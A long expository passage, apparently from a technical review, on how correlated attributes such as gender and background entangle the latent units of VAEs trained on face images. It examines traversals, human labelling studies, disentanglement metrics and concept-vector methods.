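The proposition also allows units that aren't mixtures. In the example, one unit could record only the background and a second could record whatever the background doesn't predict about the face. This code fits the data perfectly, but raising the first unit still makes the face more feminine, as with the earlier encoder that responds only to the wall.

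This proposition is different from an earlier, better-known result with which people sometimes confuse it. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that learning disentangled units from unlabelled data is impossible in general, even when the attributes are independent. They showed that any set of independent attributes can be scrambled in infinitely many ways so that every new variable depends on every old one but the distribution stays the same. Rotating two independent bell curves by 45° is a simple example. The original and scrambled variables generate exactly the same images, so no number of images can show which set is the true one.

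The disentangled model therefore does as well as entangled ones when the attributes are independent, but worse when the attributes are correlated and the units are independent. Locatello and colleagues stress that their theorem covers arbitrary data, and that real data may have structure that a well-chosen method can use. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) repeats that some models may naturally settle on the disentangled solution, even though the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

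### What happened in 2,880 trained models

Träuble and colleagues measured how much this matters in practice by training 2,880 models without labels on images whose attributes they controlled. They used dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D, which shows a robot arm. In each version of a dataset, they correlated one pair of attributes, such as an object's size and the angle of view, and left the rest independent. For each version and strength of correlation, they trained 180 models, using β-VAE and five related methods with six settings per method and five random starts per setting.

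They drew the values of the correlated pair, c₁ and c₂, with probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(c_1 - \alpha c_2)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where α puts the two attributes on the same scale. A smaller σ keeps the pair closer to a straight line, so it means a stronger correlation. The values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 correspond to correlation coefficients of roughly 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. At σ = 0.2 the pair is about as strongly correlated as lipstick and "Male" are in CelebA.

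To measure the result, they trained a classifier to predict each attribute from the units and noted how much it relied on each unit. They then linked every attribute to the units that mattered for it, dropping links weaker than some cut-off. The pairwise entanglement score is the highest cut-off at which two attributes are still connected through shared units, so a higher score means more entanglement. The averages were:

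| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Other pairs in the same images (median) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| dSprites: rotation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Other pairs in the same images (median) | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: two movements of the arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
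| Other pairs in the same images (median) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Shapes3D shows a large effect that nearly disappears at σ = 0.7. Two more Shapes3D versions, which paired an object's colour with its size or with the viewing angle, scored 0.29 and 0.25 at σ = 0.2. The paper calls the correlated pair's score substantially higher in all the datasets. That seems too strong for dSprites and MPI3D, where the differences are only about 0.04 even at the strongest correlation. The correlated pair scores higher in every dataset, but the size of the difference clearly depends on the images.

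The traversals on Shapes3D match the linear example well. At the two stronger correlations, the models typically had two units that each changed both attributes. One changed them along the line of the correlation and the other across it, usually over a short range that stayed within what the training images contained.

Despite its entangled units, the Shapes3D model with the best disentanglement score at σ = 0.2 correctly reconstructed images whose combinations of size and angle had essentially no chance of appearing in training. The codes for these images extended the grid formed by the training images' codes, and changing the units for other attributes still changed those attributes as expected. This makes sense if two mixed units together hold the same information as two units that each encode one attribute.

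A model that has lost a unit should do worse at reconstructing images that break the correlation. In the linear example with one surviving unit, if a man's face is one standard deviation more masculine than average and the background is one standard deviation lighter than average, the model reconstructs a light background and a face slightly more feminine than average. A face model that makes this kind of error may have no separate unit for gendered appearance, but one that reconstructs such images well may still have entangled units.

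The scores themselves don't carry over to faces. Träuble and colleagues correlated one pair at a time among a handful of attributes, while CelebA's labels form correlated bundles of more than a dozen. Their models had ten units for those few attributes, but a face model of the same size has far more attributes than units, so the compression penalty should leave more attributes without a unit. Gendered appearance also can't be described by a single quantity, as the size of a cube can. They say it remains open whether their findings extend to high-resolution images.

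Soulos and Isik found apparently separate units for background and gender in a face model. This is consistent with the proposition, which is about the best possible fit and not what every training run produces.

### When separation without labels is possible

Träuble and colleagues removed much of the entanglement with a few labels or pairs of related images. Other researchers argue that a model can separate the attributes using only unlabelled images if the attributes affect the images in certain ways.

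Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, consider attributes that each change a separate set of pixels. They prove that if the learned units are also required to change separate sets of pixels, they recover the true attributes, however strongly those are correlated. This requirement would exclude both tilted components in the linear example, because each changes the background and the face together, but an ordinary VAE doesn't impose it.

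Photographs don't fully meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires that no attribute can be split into parts that affect separate pixels, but the left and right sides of a background can vary separately. A unit could then combine one side with the face. Long hair also covers part of the background, so the two attributes share some pixels. A second theorem by Matthes and colleagues allows some overlap, under further conditions, as long as neither attribute's pixels include all of the other's. Overall brightness doesn't meet that requirement either, because it changes every pixel.

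*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) allows different attributes to affect the same pixels. It requires their effects to be orthogonal at every point, and every combination of values to be possible, even if some are rare. It proves that, under these and some technical conditions, unlabelled data determine the attributes up to their order and scale. Hair length and gender are one of its examples of attributes that are distinct but statistically dependent.

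Orthogonality alone isn't enough, because the tilted components in the linear example are orthogonal too. But if both attributes have hard limits, such as a darkest and a lightest background, the possible combinations fill a rectangle whose sides run along the true attributes. This shape stays the same even if most photographs lie near a diagonal. Tilted axes don't line up with the sides, so the sides are a clue to the true attributes. This clue is missing when the attributes follow bell curves, which have no edges.

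*Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) turns a similar idea into a training method. The method encourages the units to cover all combinations of values, in any proportions, rather than to be independent. Adding it to existing methods improved disentanglement by more than 60% on common benchmarks when the correlations changed.

Whether such results help with faces depends on both the photographs and the model. *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning* (2022), a reply to an earlier claim that separation was possible, points out that proofs of this kind normally rest on assumptions about how the data arose; ruling out the known counterexamples isn't enough. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (late 2025) still called fully unsupervised recovery of causally related attributes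 an open challenge.

CelebA contains every combination of values for some pairs of attributes but not for others. It has some blond men but hardly any women with full beards, so a method that relies on seeing every combination has little evidence for separating beards from gender.

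## What can be learned from varying a unit and looking at the faces?

Researchers can't determine from theory which attributes a particular face model has separated, so they examine the trained model, usually with a latent traversal, in which they vary one unit and look at the decoded faces. These images show only how the decoder's output changes for one starting face over one range of values, and other faces or ranges could give different results.

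### How a traversal can hide an attribute

Suppose raising a unit's value lightens the background and makes the face more feminine. If the starting picture has a white background, viewers will see only the face change, because the background can't get any lighter. If it has a dark background, they will see both changes.

Changing the same unit may also affect different faces differently. In *Discond-VAE*, Choi, Hwang and Kang (2020) show traversals of a CelebA model that sorts faces into classes without using labels. Changing one unit turned women's faces into men's for starting faces from one class but not from another. The model is designed to let some units have a different meaning in each class, so an ordinary VAE may not show such a sharp contrast. But an ordinary VAE's decoder is also nonlinear, so the effect of one unit can still depend on the values of the others.

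The range over which a unit is varied also affects what a viewer notices. In the linear example, a row from −3 to 3 changed gendered appearance by two standard deviations, but a row from −1 to 1 would change it by only 0.7, which a viewer could easily miss. Soulos and Isik labelled their units from traversals between −2 and 2, but the example rows printed in their paper run from −1 to 1.

A wide range can mislead in the opposite way, by exaggerating what a weak unit does. In a linear VAE, if a unit carries R nats of information, the encoder's means for different photographs have a variance of 1 − e^(−2R). At 0.1 nats their standard deviation is 0.43, so the ends of a row from −3 to 3 show changes about seven times as large as the unit's typical contribution to a reconstruction.

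The name a unit gets also depends on what the viewer is looking for. Someone who hopes to find a gender unit will watch the face, see it become more feminine and consider the name confirmed. The wall behind the face gets paler at the same time, but that doesn't contradict the name and is easy to overlook in a tightly cropped picture. Someone interested in lighting could look at the same row of images and call the unit a background unit.

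### Two studies in which people named units

Soulos and Isik trained 480 models on CelebA and kept the one with the best numerical disentanglement score. It was a FactorVAE, a VAE variant with an added penalty for statistical dependence between units. They then labelled its 24 units themselves, using animated traversals of 15 faces that the model had not seen in training.

They labelled 16 units. For 14, both authors agreed on the label for most of the faces. For the other two, a head-elevation unit and a hair unit, only one author had a consistent label. The 16 include the "background" and "gender appearance" units mentioned earlier and five units for hair or the hairline.

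The paper counts eight units as entangled because it couldn't label them consistently. But two of the labelled units have mixed names, "lighting/face width" and "3D rotation/lighting", so at least ten units are entangled. Varying the "smile" unit sometimes also adds sunglasses, which the paper attributes to people in sunglasses tending to smile in CelebA.

The majority rule also limits what we can learn from a label. A unit can keep its label even if it has a different effect in up to seven of the 15 faces. "Gender appearance" was the change that both authors named most often, but the background may have changed too.

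Higgins and colleagues showed 300 outsiders 11 transformations, each applied to two faces. They produced the two versions by varying matching units in two separately trained models from −3 to 3. For each transformation, participants chose one of 17 options.

On average, 32.1% of participants chose the most popular option for a unit, compared with 11.8% expected by chance. Agreement was above 30% for six of the 11 units and ranged from 10.9%, slightly below chance, to 70.5%. The study tested whether people could agree on the units' meanings at all, and for some units they could. But on average, about two thirds of participants did not choose the most popular option.

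Participants could choose only from sixteen facial features or personal characteristics, such as nose size, hair length, age, ethnicity and gender, or "none of the above". The researchers had taken the sixteen from a longer list of descriptors meant for drawing recognizable faces. There was no option for background, lighting or skin tone. Leaving out the background did no harm, because it was the same in every training image, but a participant who noticed the skin getting lighter had to choose "ethnicity", "none of the above" or some other change.

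For some units, participants split their votes between related options, such as gender and hair length, or age and hair density. They may have all noticed the same change and described it differently, or the unit may have changed both attributes and each participant reported the one they noticed more. A menu that allows only one answer can't distinguish these cases. Letting participants tick every attribute that changed would have given better evidence about entanglement.

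### Comparisons with brain responses

Both groups went on to compare their units with brain activity, where misnaming a unit can lead to a wrong conclusion about the brain. Suppose a "gender" unit also varies with the lightness of the background. The activity of a brain region that responds only to lightness will then correlate with the unit, and researchers may report that the region responds to gender. This can happen even if the unit encodes only gender, as long as women appear against lighter backgrounds in the pictures shown. Researchers would then have to control the backgrounds in the pictures, since a better-disentangled model wouldn't solve the problem.

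Higgins and colleagues kept the background constant. They used recordings from 159 neurons in a face-processing area of two macaques' brains, made while the animals looked at greyscale faces on plain grey. One neuron's responses varied mainly with the unit that raters had named "gender", and the paper describes that neuron as sensitive to gender. Hair length might still explain this result.

The source of the pictures is another possible confounder. Two of the seven collections supplied 68% of the faces. The researchers chose pictures with normal lighting, but cameras or the proportion of women may still have differed between collections. A unit or a neuron could then appear to follow gender while partly following the source. Repeating the comparison within a single collection would test this.

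Soulos and Isik used brain scans of four people who had each looked at about 8,000 CelebA faces, redrawn by a model that combines a VAE with a GAN. They don't mention removing the backgrounds or making them equal. One of their "background" units significantly predicted activity in the fusiform face area, a region known for responding to faces. The "smile" and "skin tone" units and one entangled unit did too, but the "gender appearance" unit did not.

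This may mean that the region responds to what surrounds a face. But the "background" unit could also carry some facial attribute that neither author noticed, or the backgrounds could be correlated with the faces in the test set, which had only 20 pictures. In a random set of 20 faces, two unrelated attributes will have a correlation beyond ±0.3 about one time in five. The paper warns that a unit can predict a region's activity even if the region isn't selective for what the unit represents.

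The same concern applies to the test of facial identity, in which a computer used the brain scans to decide which of two test pictures a person had seen. A distinctive backdrop could help with that as much as a distinctive face. The units labelled as irrelevant to identity, including both background units, gave the lowest accuracy. This suggests that backdrops weren't the main clue, provided that information about the background stayed out of the "hair" and "gender appearance" units.

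### Mixed traversals on CelebA

Several other papers show CelebA traversals where attributes change together. Abid and Zou (2019), in *Contrastive Variational Autoencoder Enhances Salient Features*, trained an ordinary VAE with only two units. Varying them mostly changed skin colour and either the background or the direction of the face. A model with so few units has to combine attributes, but the result still shows which attributes it encoded.

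The researchers also trained ordinary VAEs on subsets of CelebA. In a model trained only on people wearing glasses, changes in the glasses were mixed with changes in skin colour and background, and mainly separated dark glasses from light ones or none. A model trained on people in hats separated white hats from dark ones or none. These results fit the earlier point that a VAE prioritizes whatever changes the most pixel values. However, the researchers judged the pictures by eye and presented them as a contrast to their own method, which gave them a reason to emphasize the mixing.

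An experiment by Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026), in *PCA-VAE*, is closer to the example of background and gender. Their model, trained on CelebA-HQ, applies PCA to the encoder's output and, despite its name, adds no random noise to the code. They varied its first five units from −2 to 2 on a single face. They describe the first as changing the background from dark to bright and the third as changing the face from masculine to feminine.

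The first unit is also described as "global illumination", which is different from background. Brighter lighting would lighten both the face and the wall, while a change of background would affect only the wall. A single face gives little evidence about whether either unit works the same way for other people. Using PCA does not guarantee that the attributes are separated, as the linear example showed.

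The paper's supplement shows two units that clearly mix attributes. Raising the eighth unit made the face smile and look more feminine, and lowering it made the face sadder and more masculine. With the tenth, sunglasses and a confident pose tended to appear with more masculine features. Lu and colleagues think the mixing probably reflects attributes that occur together in the data rather than a fault of the model.

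The label counts support this explanation better for sunglasses than for smiles, because eyeglasses are much more common among CelebA's men, while smiling is only slightly more common among its women. PCA can also mix uncorrelated attributes, so correlation isn't the only possible cause.

Correlations in the dataset are easy to offer as an explanation after the fact. Soulos and Isik saw smiles appear with sunglasses, and Lu and colleagues saw sunglasses appear with masculine features. Both groups pointed to the dataset without counting how often the attributes occur together. CelebA labels eyeglasses but not sunglasses, so an exact count would require new labels.

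*Commutator-Induced Uncertainty in VAEs*, by Dehdarirad, Felsberg and colleagues (2026), claims that its model separates background colour from skin tone better than an earlier model called CFASL. The evidence is a figure with a few traversals from each model. The paper also reports a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 66.27 on CelebA, against 77.59 for CFASL. FID measures realism by comparing generated images with real ones as a group, so a model with entangled units could still get a good (low) score.

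Dehdarirad and colleagues measured disentanglement on computer-drawn images, where they knew the true attributes. Their model scored 0.89 on dSprites, against 0.80 for CFASL. On Shapes3D it scored 0.84 against 0.83, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. Neither result shows whether the model separates walls from skin in photographs.

A simple measurement of background colour would be more informative than a few selected rows. A researcher could run the same traversal from several hundred starting faces and average the pixels in the top corners of the images at each step. If those averages hardly change while the faces become more feminine, the unit probably doesn't affect background colour, at least over that range. None of these three papers reports such a measurement.

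### Testing whether people understand a unit

People may agree on a name for a unit without understanding what it does. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, tested that understanding more directly by asking people to use the units. Participants saw a starting image and a target image, both produced by the model, with a slider for each unit. They moved the sliders until the two images matched closely enough, and could skip a question after trying for a set time.

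Someone who understands the sliders should need fewer attempts, so the researchers recorded how often participants succeeded, how long they took, how far they moved the sliders and how large the remaining error was. They set each slider's limits to the lowest and highest values in the codes of held-out images, which avoids an arbitrary range.

They first compared three kinds of model on dSprites and on Sinelines, a set of curves that each combine a straight line with a wave. One model used the true attributes as its units, one was a VAE, and one was an ordinary autoencoder with heavily entangled units. Fifteen people per dataset tried all three. The share of questions they solved was:

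| Model | dSprites | Sinelines |
|---|---|---|
| True attributes as units | 75% | 83% |
| VAE | 51% | 63% |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 15% | 34% |

Other participants did a task closer to an ordinary traversal. They saw an image and guessed whether one unit's value was low, medium or high, using either traversals or groups of example images. This task didn't clearly distinguish the models. In the version with example images, people who worked with Sinelines were right more often for the autoencoder (81%) than for the model with the true attributes (65%).

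Interviews suggest this was because participants could answer by finding the most similar picture, without working out what the unit did. They also rated their own confidence and understanding nearly the same for all the models. A researcher's sense of understanding a traversal is therefore poor evidence that the unit is disentangled.

The layout of a traversal affected the answers too. People had trouble with a unit that moved a shape sideways, in the same direction as the row of pictures, but were almost always right about one that moved it up and down.

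Ross and colleagues also tested the slider task on handwritten digits, but not on faces. A version for faces would need a different way to score the match. Their score compared images pixel by pixel, and eight of the ten people interviewed about the digits said it didn't fit how similar the images looked. With faces, matching a large plain wall in the background could raise such a score more than getting the face right. Two dozen sliders might also be hard to manage.

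Correlated attributes cause a further difficulty, because the task's targets come from the codes of ordinary images. If a unit changes gender and background together, and most of the feminine faces among the targets have light backgrounds, a participant who thinks of it as a gender unit will often succeed. Targets based on rarer combinations, such as feminine faces against dark walls, would make the mistake easier to discover, because after making the face feminine the participant would have to find another slider to darken the wall again.

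Even then, success would show only that people can control the images the model can make. A model that has lost its gender unit, as in the linear example, would already have altered the target face.

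## Can scores and labels show what a unit encodes?

Researchers can run thousands of labelled photographs through the encoder and measure how each unit's values relate to each label, instead of asking people to judge traversals. This replaces opinions with measurements, but the measurements show what a unit encodes only in the predictive sense. A unit that responds only to the background can seem to encode gender if background and gender are correlated in the dataset.

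### Matching units to labels

The simplest way to match a unit to a label is to calculate their correlation. This works only for roughly linear relationships, so it could miss a unit that adds glasses at both ends of its range and removes them in the middle. Mutual information, which measures how much knowing a unit's value reduces uncertainty about the label, would detect that unit. Researchers also use a probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts the label from all the units together, and check which units contribute most to the prediction.

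Disentanglement scores summarize how well units match attributes across a whole model. *Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and Their Evaluation* (2020) distinguishes scores that require someone to change an image's attributes from scores that need only a table of how strongly each unit relates to each attribute. Two well-known scores, the mutual information gap and DCI, use such a table.

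Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, introduced the mutual information gap (MIG). For each attribute, they find the unit that shares the most information with it and subtract the information shared by the runner-up:

$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I(z_{(1)};v_k) - I(z_{(2)};v_k)}{H(v_k)}$$

Here K is the number of attributes, z₍₁₎ and z₍₂₎ are the two units most informative about attribute v_k, and H(v_k) is the information needed to specify the attribute's value. The score is 1 if, for each attribute, one unit fully determines its value and no other unit carries any information about it.

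Reddy, L and Balasubramanian (2021) point out in *On Causally Disentangled Representations* that MIG falls when two units share one attribute, but not necessarily when one unit carries two attributes. Chen and colleagues' own CelebA model has a unit that they label both "mustache" and "glasses". If no other unit carries much information about either attribute, this unit produces a large gap for both.

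Correlated attributes make this worse. Suppose half the photographs have a light background and half show women, and a photograph counts as a match if it shows a woman against a light background or a man against a dark one. The table compares a model with a perfect unit for each attribute to a model with a perfect background unit and no gender unit.

| Share of matching photographs | Correlation | MIG with separate units | MIG with only a background unit |
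|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.77 |

In the better model, the gender unit also predicts the background, which narrows the gap between the best and second-best predictors of the background. The worse model has no gender unit, so it has no strong second predictor to narrow the gap. At a correlation of 0.8, about as strong as the one between lipstick and "Male" in CelebA, the worse model gets the higher score.

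### DCI

DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, train one probe per attribute and record how important each unit is to it. If P_ij is the share of unit i's total importance that goes to attribute j, the unit's disentanglement is

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}$$

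A unit's disentanglement score is 1 if the unit helps to predict only one attribute and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. The model's score is an average that gives little weight to units that predict nothing. Completeness applies the same formula in the other direction, to measure whether each attribute depends on a single unit. Informativeness is based on the probes' prediction error.

Eastwood and Williams tested DCI on computer-drawn teapots without backgrounds, sampling the teapots' angles and colours independently. The same VAE scored 0.67 for disentanglement with a linear probe and 0.86 with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. A DCI score is therefore hard to interpret unless we know which probe produced it.

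When attributes are correlated, even a unit that responds to only one of them can have a low disentanglement score. For example, background and gender might have a correlation of 0.4 in a set of photographs, and a unit that responds only to background might have a correlation of 0.9 with it. If no other unit is informative, a linear probe gives this unit a weight of 0.9 for background and 0.36 for gender. Background accounts for 71% of the total weight and gender for 29%, so the unit's disentanglement score is 0.14. The score would be 1 if the attributes were uncorrelated.

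Adding an equally good gender unit raises the score only to 0.60. Because neither unit measures its attribute perfectly, each still slightly improves the prediction of the other attribute.

A high score isn't conclusive either, because a unit that predicts one concept well may still affect others in the output when it is changed. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested this in language models, using generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They extracted features with sparse autoencoders, which describe a model's internal activity with many units, few of them active at once. The features had high predictive scores for disentanglement, but changing the top feature for one concept often changed other concepts in the output. Face models may behave differently.

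Mueller and colleagues also varied the correlation between two concepts in the training data. Probes identified the concepts about equally well at correlations up to 0.5 and less well at higher ones. Several pairs of CelebA attributes have correlations above 0.5.

### Controlling for the background

A natural remedy is to ask whether the unit still predicts gender once we take the background into account. In the example above, the unit's correlation with gender is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, which could easily persuade someone that it encodes gender. The partial correlation removes the part that the background explains:

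$$r_{zg\cdot b} = \frac{r_{zg} - r_{zb}\,r_{gb}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{zb}^2)(1-r_{gb}^2)}}$$

Here z, g and b stand for the unit, gender and background. The numerator is 0.36 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0, so the unit's correlation with gender disappears when we control for background. If we control for gender instead, the unit's correlation with background barely changes, from 0.90 to 0.88. From these two results we would correctly conclude that the unit encodes background.

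But this requires an accurate measurement of the background. Suppose stray hair and patterned walls add enough random error to reduce all of the background's correlations to 0.7 of their true size. Its correlation with the unit falls to 0.63 and its correlation with gender to 0.28, while the unit's correlation with gender stays at 0.36. The partial correlation is now

$$\frac{0.36 - 0.63 \times 0.28}{\sqrt{(1-0.63^2)(1-0.28^2)}} \approx 0.25$$

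The unit responds only to the background, but it appears to encode gender even after we control for the background. A larger sample makes this mistake more convincing. With 10,000 photographs, the standard error is about 0.01, so an estimate of 0.25 looks highly significant.

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) reports the same problem in simulated social science studies. False findings were most common when samples were large and measurements were only moderately reliable, with error rates sometimes close to 100%.

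A better measurement reduces the false signal, but some remains even when the error is small. If the measured background correlations are 95% of their true values, the partial correlation is still 0.07. Researchers can also estimate and correct for the error, for example by measuring each background twice with methods that are unlikely to make the same mistakes. In the example, dividing the two measured background correlations by 0.7 brings the partial correlation back to 0. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate measurement error together with the relationships of interest.

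A partial correlation can also exaggerate a real but tiny effect. The surviving unit in the linear VAE described earlier barely changes when only gendered appearance varies. Yet its partial correlation with gendered appearance, given the background, is 1, because gendered appearance explains all of the small variation that the background doesn't. Regression coefficients would be more informative here because they measure the size of each effect.

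The calculation doesn't show how the attributes are related, either. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* notes that the same statistical test applies whether the controlled variable is a confounder or a step in a causal chain. If a unit responds only to beards, controlling for beards removes its correlation with gender. Controlling for the background does the same for a unit that responds only to the background, although most people would consider a beard, but not the background, part of gendered appearance.

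Nobody can control for an attribute they haven't measured, such as background colour in CelebA. This also limits training methods that aim to make units independent once a known attribute is fixed.

### A test with correlated faces

Chen and colleagues introduced MIG alongside β-TCVAE, a version of the β-VAE that adds weight only to the part of the compression penalty that measures statistical dependence between units. They tested it on four versions of a dataset of computer-generated 3D faces in which only the horizontal and vertical angles varied. The two angles were independent and evenly distributed in the first version, independent but unevenly distributed in the second, dependent but uncorrelated in the third, and correlated in the fourth.

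β-TCVAE had higher MIG scores than the ordinary β-VAE and InfoGAN, a GAN trained to make part of its code recoverable from the image. The researchers acknowledge that uneven sampling made a disentangled model less likely. Even so, they conclude that β-TCVAE has "no problem in finding the correct factors of variation" in this simple dataset.

The correlation in this test was fairly weak. The most common combination of angles was only four times as common as the rarest, so the correlation was at most about 0.5. By comparison, women who aren't blond are 52 times as common as blond men in CelebA's training set.

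Träuble and colleagues also object that Chen and colleagues didn't study the units in detail, and that a score averaged over all attributes can miss one entangled pair. If a model has perfect gaps for 38 of 40 attributes and gaps of zero for the other two, its MIG is still 0.95. Träuble and colleagues' Shapes3D model with the best DCI score, described earlier, still had entangled units, so they also used the pairwise entanglement score.

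Their objection about averaging barely applies to the 3D-faces test, because the correlated angles were the only two attributes. The angles were only weakly correlated, and MIG changes with correlation. These are better reasons to doubt that the result would extend to CelebA.

### Attribute vectors

Researchers look for latent directions in VAEs too, since an attribute may be spread over many units. Hou, Sun and colleagues (2016) did this in *Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder*, using a VAE with 100 latent units, trained on CelebA. To find the vector for eyeglasses, they averaged the codes of 1,000 pictures with glasses and subtracted the average for 1,000 pictures without. Adding this vector to a face's code puts glasses on the face.

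Hou and colleagues calculated vectors for 13 attributes in the same way and compared them. The vector for "Attractive" correlated strongly and positively with the one for makeup, and negatively with the one for "Male". They consider this reasonable because people generally regard women as more attractive and women wear more makeup. But this explains why the labels are correlated, and correlated labels alone could make the vectors correlate, whatever the model has learned.

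To see this, imagine a model with one unit that records only gender and another, on the same scale, that records only whether the background is light. Let each attribute be evenly split, with a correlation of 0.4 between them. The average woman then has a higher value than the average man on both units, so the gender vector points partly along the background unit. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For the gender and background vectors it is

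$$\frac{2 \times 0.4}{1 + 0.4^2} \approx 0.69$$

The units are perfectly disentangled, but the vectors are far from perpendicular. Adding the gender vector to a man's code would also move the background 40% of the way from dark to light. Someone who saw the result might blame the model for an effect that comes from how the researcher calculated the vector.

Background colour may well have affected Hou and colleagues' vectors. When they arranged 1,600 faces on a map so that pictures with similar codes were close together, pictures with similar black or white backgrounds tended to cluster. The codes contain information about the background, so the vector for any attribute correlated with background can include some of that information. Their comparison of vectors couldn't show this because it included no background vector.

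### Weights and patterns

The GAN method described earlier uses a linear probe's weights as the direction. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) explain why this can mislead in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. The weights show how to combine measurements to predict something, not which measurements contain information about it.

Suppose one unit equals feminine appearance plus background lightness, and a second unit equals background lightness alone. A linear probe for feminine appearance does best by subtracting the second unit from the first, so its weights are 1 and −1. The second unit gets a large weight even if gender and background are uncorrelated, because it cancels the background in the first. A researcher who reads the weights as a description of the units would wrongly conclude that the second unit encodes masculinity.

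The alternative is the pattern, which measures how each unit varies with the attribute. Up to scale, it equals the covariance matrix of the units multiplied by the probe's weights. If both attributes have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated, the pattern is 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second, which correctly shows that the second unit contains nothing about gender.

But with a correlation of 0.4, the pattern becomes 1.4 and 0.4, while the weights stay at 1 and −1. The pure background unit now has a positive pattern value because the attributes are correlated in the photographs. Neither the weights nor the pattern directly shows which attribute the encoder responds to.

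### Separating correlated concept vectors

In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) tried to separate such directions after training. They started from pattern-based concept activation vectors, which represent attributes as directions in a network's internal activity. In networks trained to recognize blond hair in CelebA, attributes that often occur together, such as smiling, high cheekbones and a slightly open mouth, had similar vectors.

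Their method adds a penalty for vectors that aren't at right angles to each other:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha\,\lVert CC^{\top} - I\rVert_F^2$$

The left term keeps each vector close to the pattern for its attribute. C is the matrix of all the vectors, and the right term is zero when every vector has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others. If α is too large, the vectors become perpendicular but stop matching their attributes.

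With a suitable α, the vectors became almost perfectly perpendicular and the average AUC fell only slightly. "Pale Skin" became easier to predict from its vector, while the AUC for "Young" fell the most. The old vector may have predicted youth partly from makeup and gender, in which case the lower AUC is a sign of success, or the penalty may have turned the vector away from youth itself. The AUC can't distinguish these explanations because the test photographs contain the same correlations.

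The researchers also used the vectors to edit faces with a diffusion autoencoder, a model whose decoder builds images from a learned code by gradually removing noise. Adding the original "necktie" vector sometimes added a moustache or glasses too. The perpendicular vector added the tie with fewer side effects. The evidence is a small set of example pictures.

A second experiment provides stronger evidence, because the researchers created the correlation themselves. They put a timestamp on 40% of the blond pictures and 0.5% of the others, so that a hair-colour classifier would learn to use it. They also added a white box to half of the pictures with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. Removing the original timestamp vector from the classifier's internal activity slightly improved its accuracy on timestamped pictures but considerably reduced it on clean ones. When they removed the perpendicular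 vector instead, the classifier did well on both.

Making two vectors perpendicular doesn't guarantee that they point in the correct directions. In the linear example from earlier, the pattern for gendered appearance points 31° away from pure gendered appearance, and the pattern for background points 9° away from pure background. In the closest perpendicular pair, both vectors are 11° off. The gender vector is greatly improved, but the background vector is slightly worse and now makes faces more masculine as it lightens the wall.

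### Scores designed for confounded data

Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, proposed a score that aims at encoding in the input sense. Their interventional robustness score estimates how far a unit would move if someone held one attribute fixed and changed all the others. It takes the largest shift for each value of the fixed attribute, averages these shifts, and compares the result with the largest shift when nothing is fixed:

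$$\text{IRS} = 1 - \frac{\text{average largest shift with the attribute fixed}}{\text{largest shift with nothing fixed}}$$

A unit that responds only to the background scores 1 for background, however strongly background and gender are correlated.

The robustness score can reveal problems that MIG-like measures miss. On dSprites, one unit ranked in the top third for disentanglement by mutual information and in the top fifth by probe importance, but in the bottom 4% for robustness. Its value closely tracked the shape's size but could also change a lot when the shape moved or turned.

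Researchers don't need to make the changes if the dataset labels every attribute that affects the images. They can group images by their value of one attribute, compare the unit's average across combinations of the other attributes, and adjust for how common those combinations are. This is easy with dSprites, which contains every combination exactly once. CelebA's forty labels allow about 1.1 trillion combinations, but the dataset has 202,599 images, so almost all combinations have no images.

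A researcher could use only gender and measured background lightness, but women and men photographed against equally light backgrounds would still differ in makeup and hair. Sorting backgrounds into "light" and "dark" would add another error, because the light backgrounds behind women may be lighter than those behind men. A unit that encodes only the background would then have different values for women and men within the "light" group, much as in the partial-correlation example.

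The method also assumes that attributes don't affect each other, although they may share a common cause. This assumption is plausible for gender and background but not for gender and beards.

Reddy and colleagues point out that two strongly correlated attributes can share a unit without lowering the robustness score much, and that a poorly trained model that reconstructs images badly can still score well. Their unconfoundedness score therefore measures whether attributes share units. It first uses the robustness score to assign a set of units to each attribute, so it needs the same labels. For every pair of attributes, it then divides the number of shared units by the number assigned to at least one of the two. The score is 1 minus the average of these fractions.

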